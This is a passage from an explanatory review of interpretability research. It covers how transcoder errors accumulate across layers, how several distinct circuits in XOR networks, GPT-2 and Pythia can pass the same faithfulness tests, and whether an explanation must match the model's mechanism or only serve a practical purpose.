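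Per-layer transcoders can also fail when errors accumulate across layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some to preserve a model's final output when each layer received clean activations from the original model. Under those conditions, the best raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. When each layer instead received activations containing the errors of earlier replacements, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting they tried, so it did worse than the best transcoders on clean activations, but its results depended much less on the test.

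### Several circuits that pass the same tests

More than one circuit in a network can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

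Testing interventions did not identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had exactly the effect that one of the algorithms predicts. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

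XOR has only four input combinations, so matching its outputs rules out few circuits. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model's tasks are much richer, which could rule out more circuits, but the model also has far more possible circuits.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for more than one circuit in GPT-2 that can work out which of two people receives something. They trained a mask to find one circuit, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500, and shared only 96. With every edge outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit always gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

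Both circuits also did well on the usual completeness test. With the first circuit's edges removed, the model was right only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing. But it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the thousands of other active edges disrupt it. So even if a model fails without the core, the core may not contain everything that can do the task.

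Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a circuit with only three edges, and could find other good circuits after excluding any one of those edges. They conclude that a language model normally supports a task with several distinct mechanisms with little shared structure. Their results establish only the weaker claim that many subsets of edges can do the task. The test counts an answer as correct even if the right name is only slightly more probable. Drori's circuit for a meaningless task is another reason for caution, since a search through a large model can assemble behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

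Circuits that look distinct may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a repeated sequence of tokens. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but edges found only for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between ranges also caused no detectable change in the computation.

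The differences here seem to come from the extraction method, which chooses among edges that are each dispensable. The method detected real differences in a control experiment where small transformers used separate components for two different rules, but it could still have missed differences between token positions or between features inside a component. Keeping only the edges that most extractions select gives a more stable circuit.

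This result doesn't hold for every set of circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* found that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find two different circuits therefore have to test each one under the other's conditions.

Sometimes alternatives arise because a group has more influence than the test requires. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and intermediate step is "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step made the model prefer that step as its answer in 28 of 32 cases, across three models. In 17 of the 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each do this alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in 4 of the 13 where it was strong.

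Roughly additive effects would produce this pattern without any separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference by 0.5 points. If the correct answer leads by 2 points, any five neurons can reverse the order, and two separate groups of five fit within the 12. If it leads by 4 points, reversing the order takes nine neurons, so any two such groups overlap. Yavuz found that adding up single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between groups, which supports the additive explanation. The finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results.

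Requiring robustness to removals doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between each component and its closest match was only about 0.5 for the read and write vectors taken separately, and 0.28 for whole components. They suspect that many sets of components could be equally faithful, and that no single set is the true one.

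### Matching the mechanism or serving a purpose

These results leave two defensible positions. One is that an explanation has to describe the steps the model takes. If we know only that a core gives the right outputs, we can't tell whether it will also do so on new inputs, or whether changing one of its parts will have the same effect in the model. The CLT lookup table, for example, is correct on all 16 inputs but wrong about which connections matter.

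Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria for people who hold this view. Such criteria might require an explanation to account for every internal state of the model and show that anything it omits has no effect. Choosing the smallest circuit is not a good substitute, because it can reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node. They also doubt that a unique answer is always attainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

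The other, pragmatic position is that an explanation is good enough if it supports the predictions or changes someone wants to make. Two circuits can then both be acceptable, even if they imply different mechanisms. This fits how engineers use approximations in other fields, and it means a short description doesn't have to include every trace of interference in a large model.

On the pragmatic view, how faithful a small core must be depends on its stated purpose. A sufficient core can predict outputs on familiar data without being necessary or complete. A core used for editing the model must also predict the effects of the edit. Claiming that the model has no other way to produce a behaviour requires completeness, which a search for one small circuit can't establish.

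The two positions differ most when nobody can list the relevant inputs in advance, as in a search for rare failures. Researchers then can't test the core on the cases that matter, so they need evidence about the mechanism to trust it. Correct predictions about unfamiliar inputs provide some of that evidence, even when the circuit isn't unique. For example, Gao and colleagues used their circuit to predict bracket errors that they then found in the full model.
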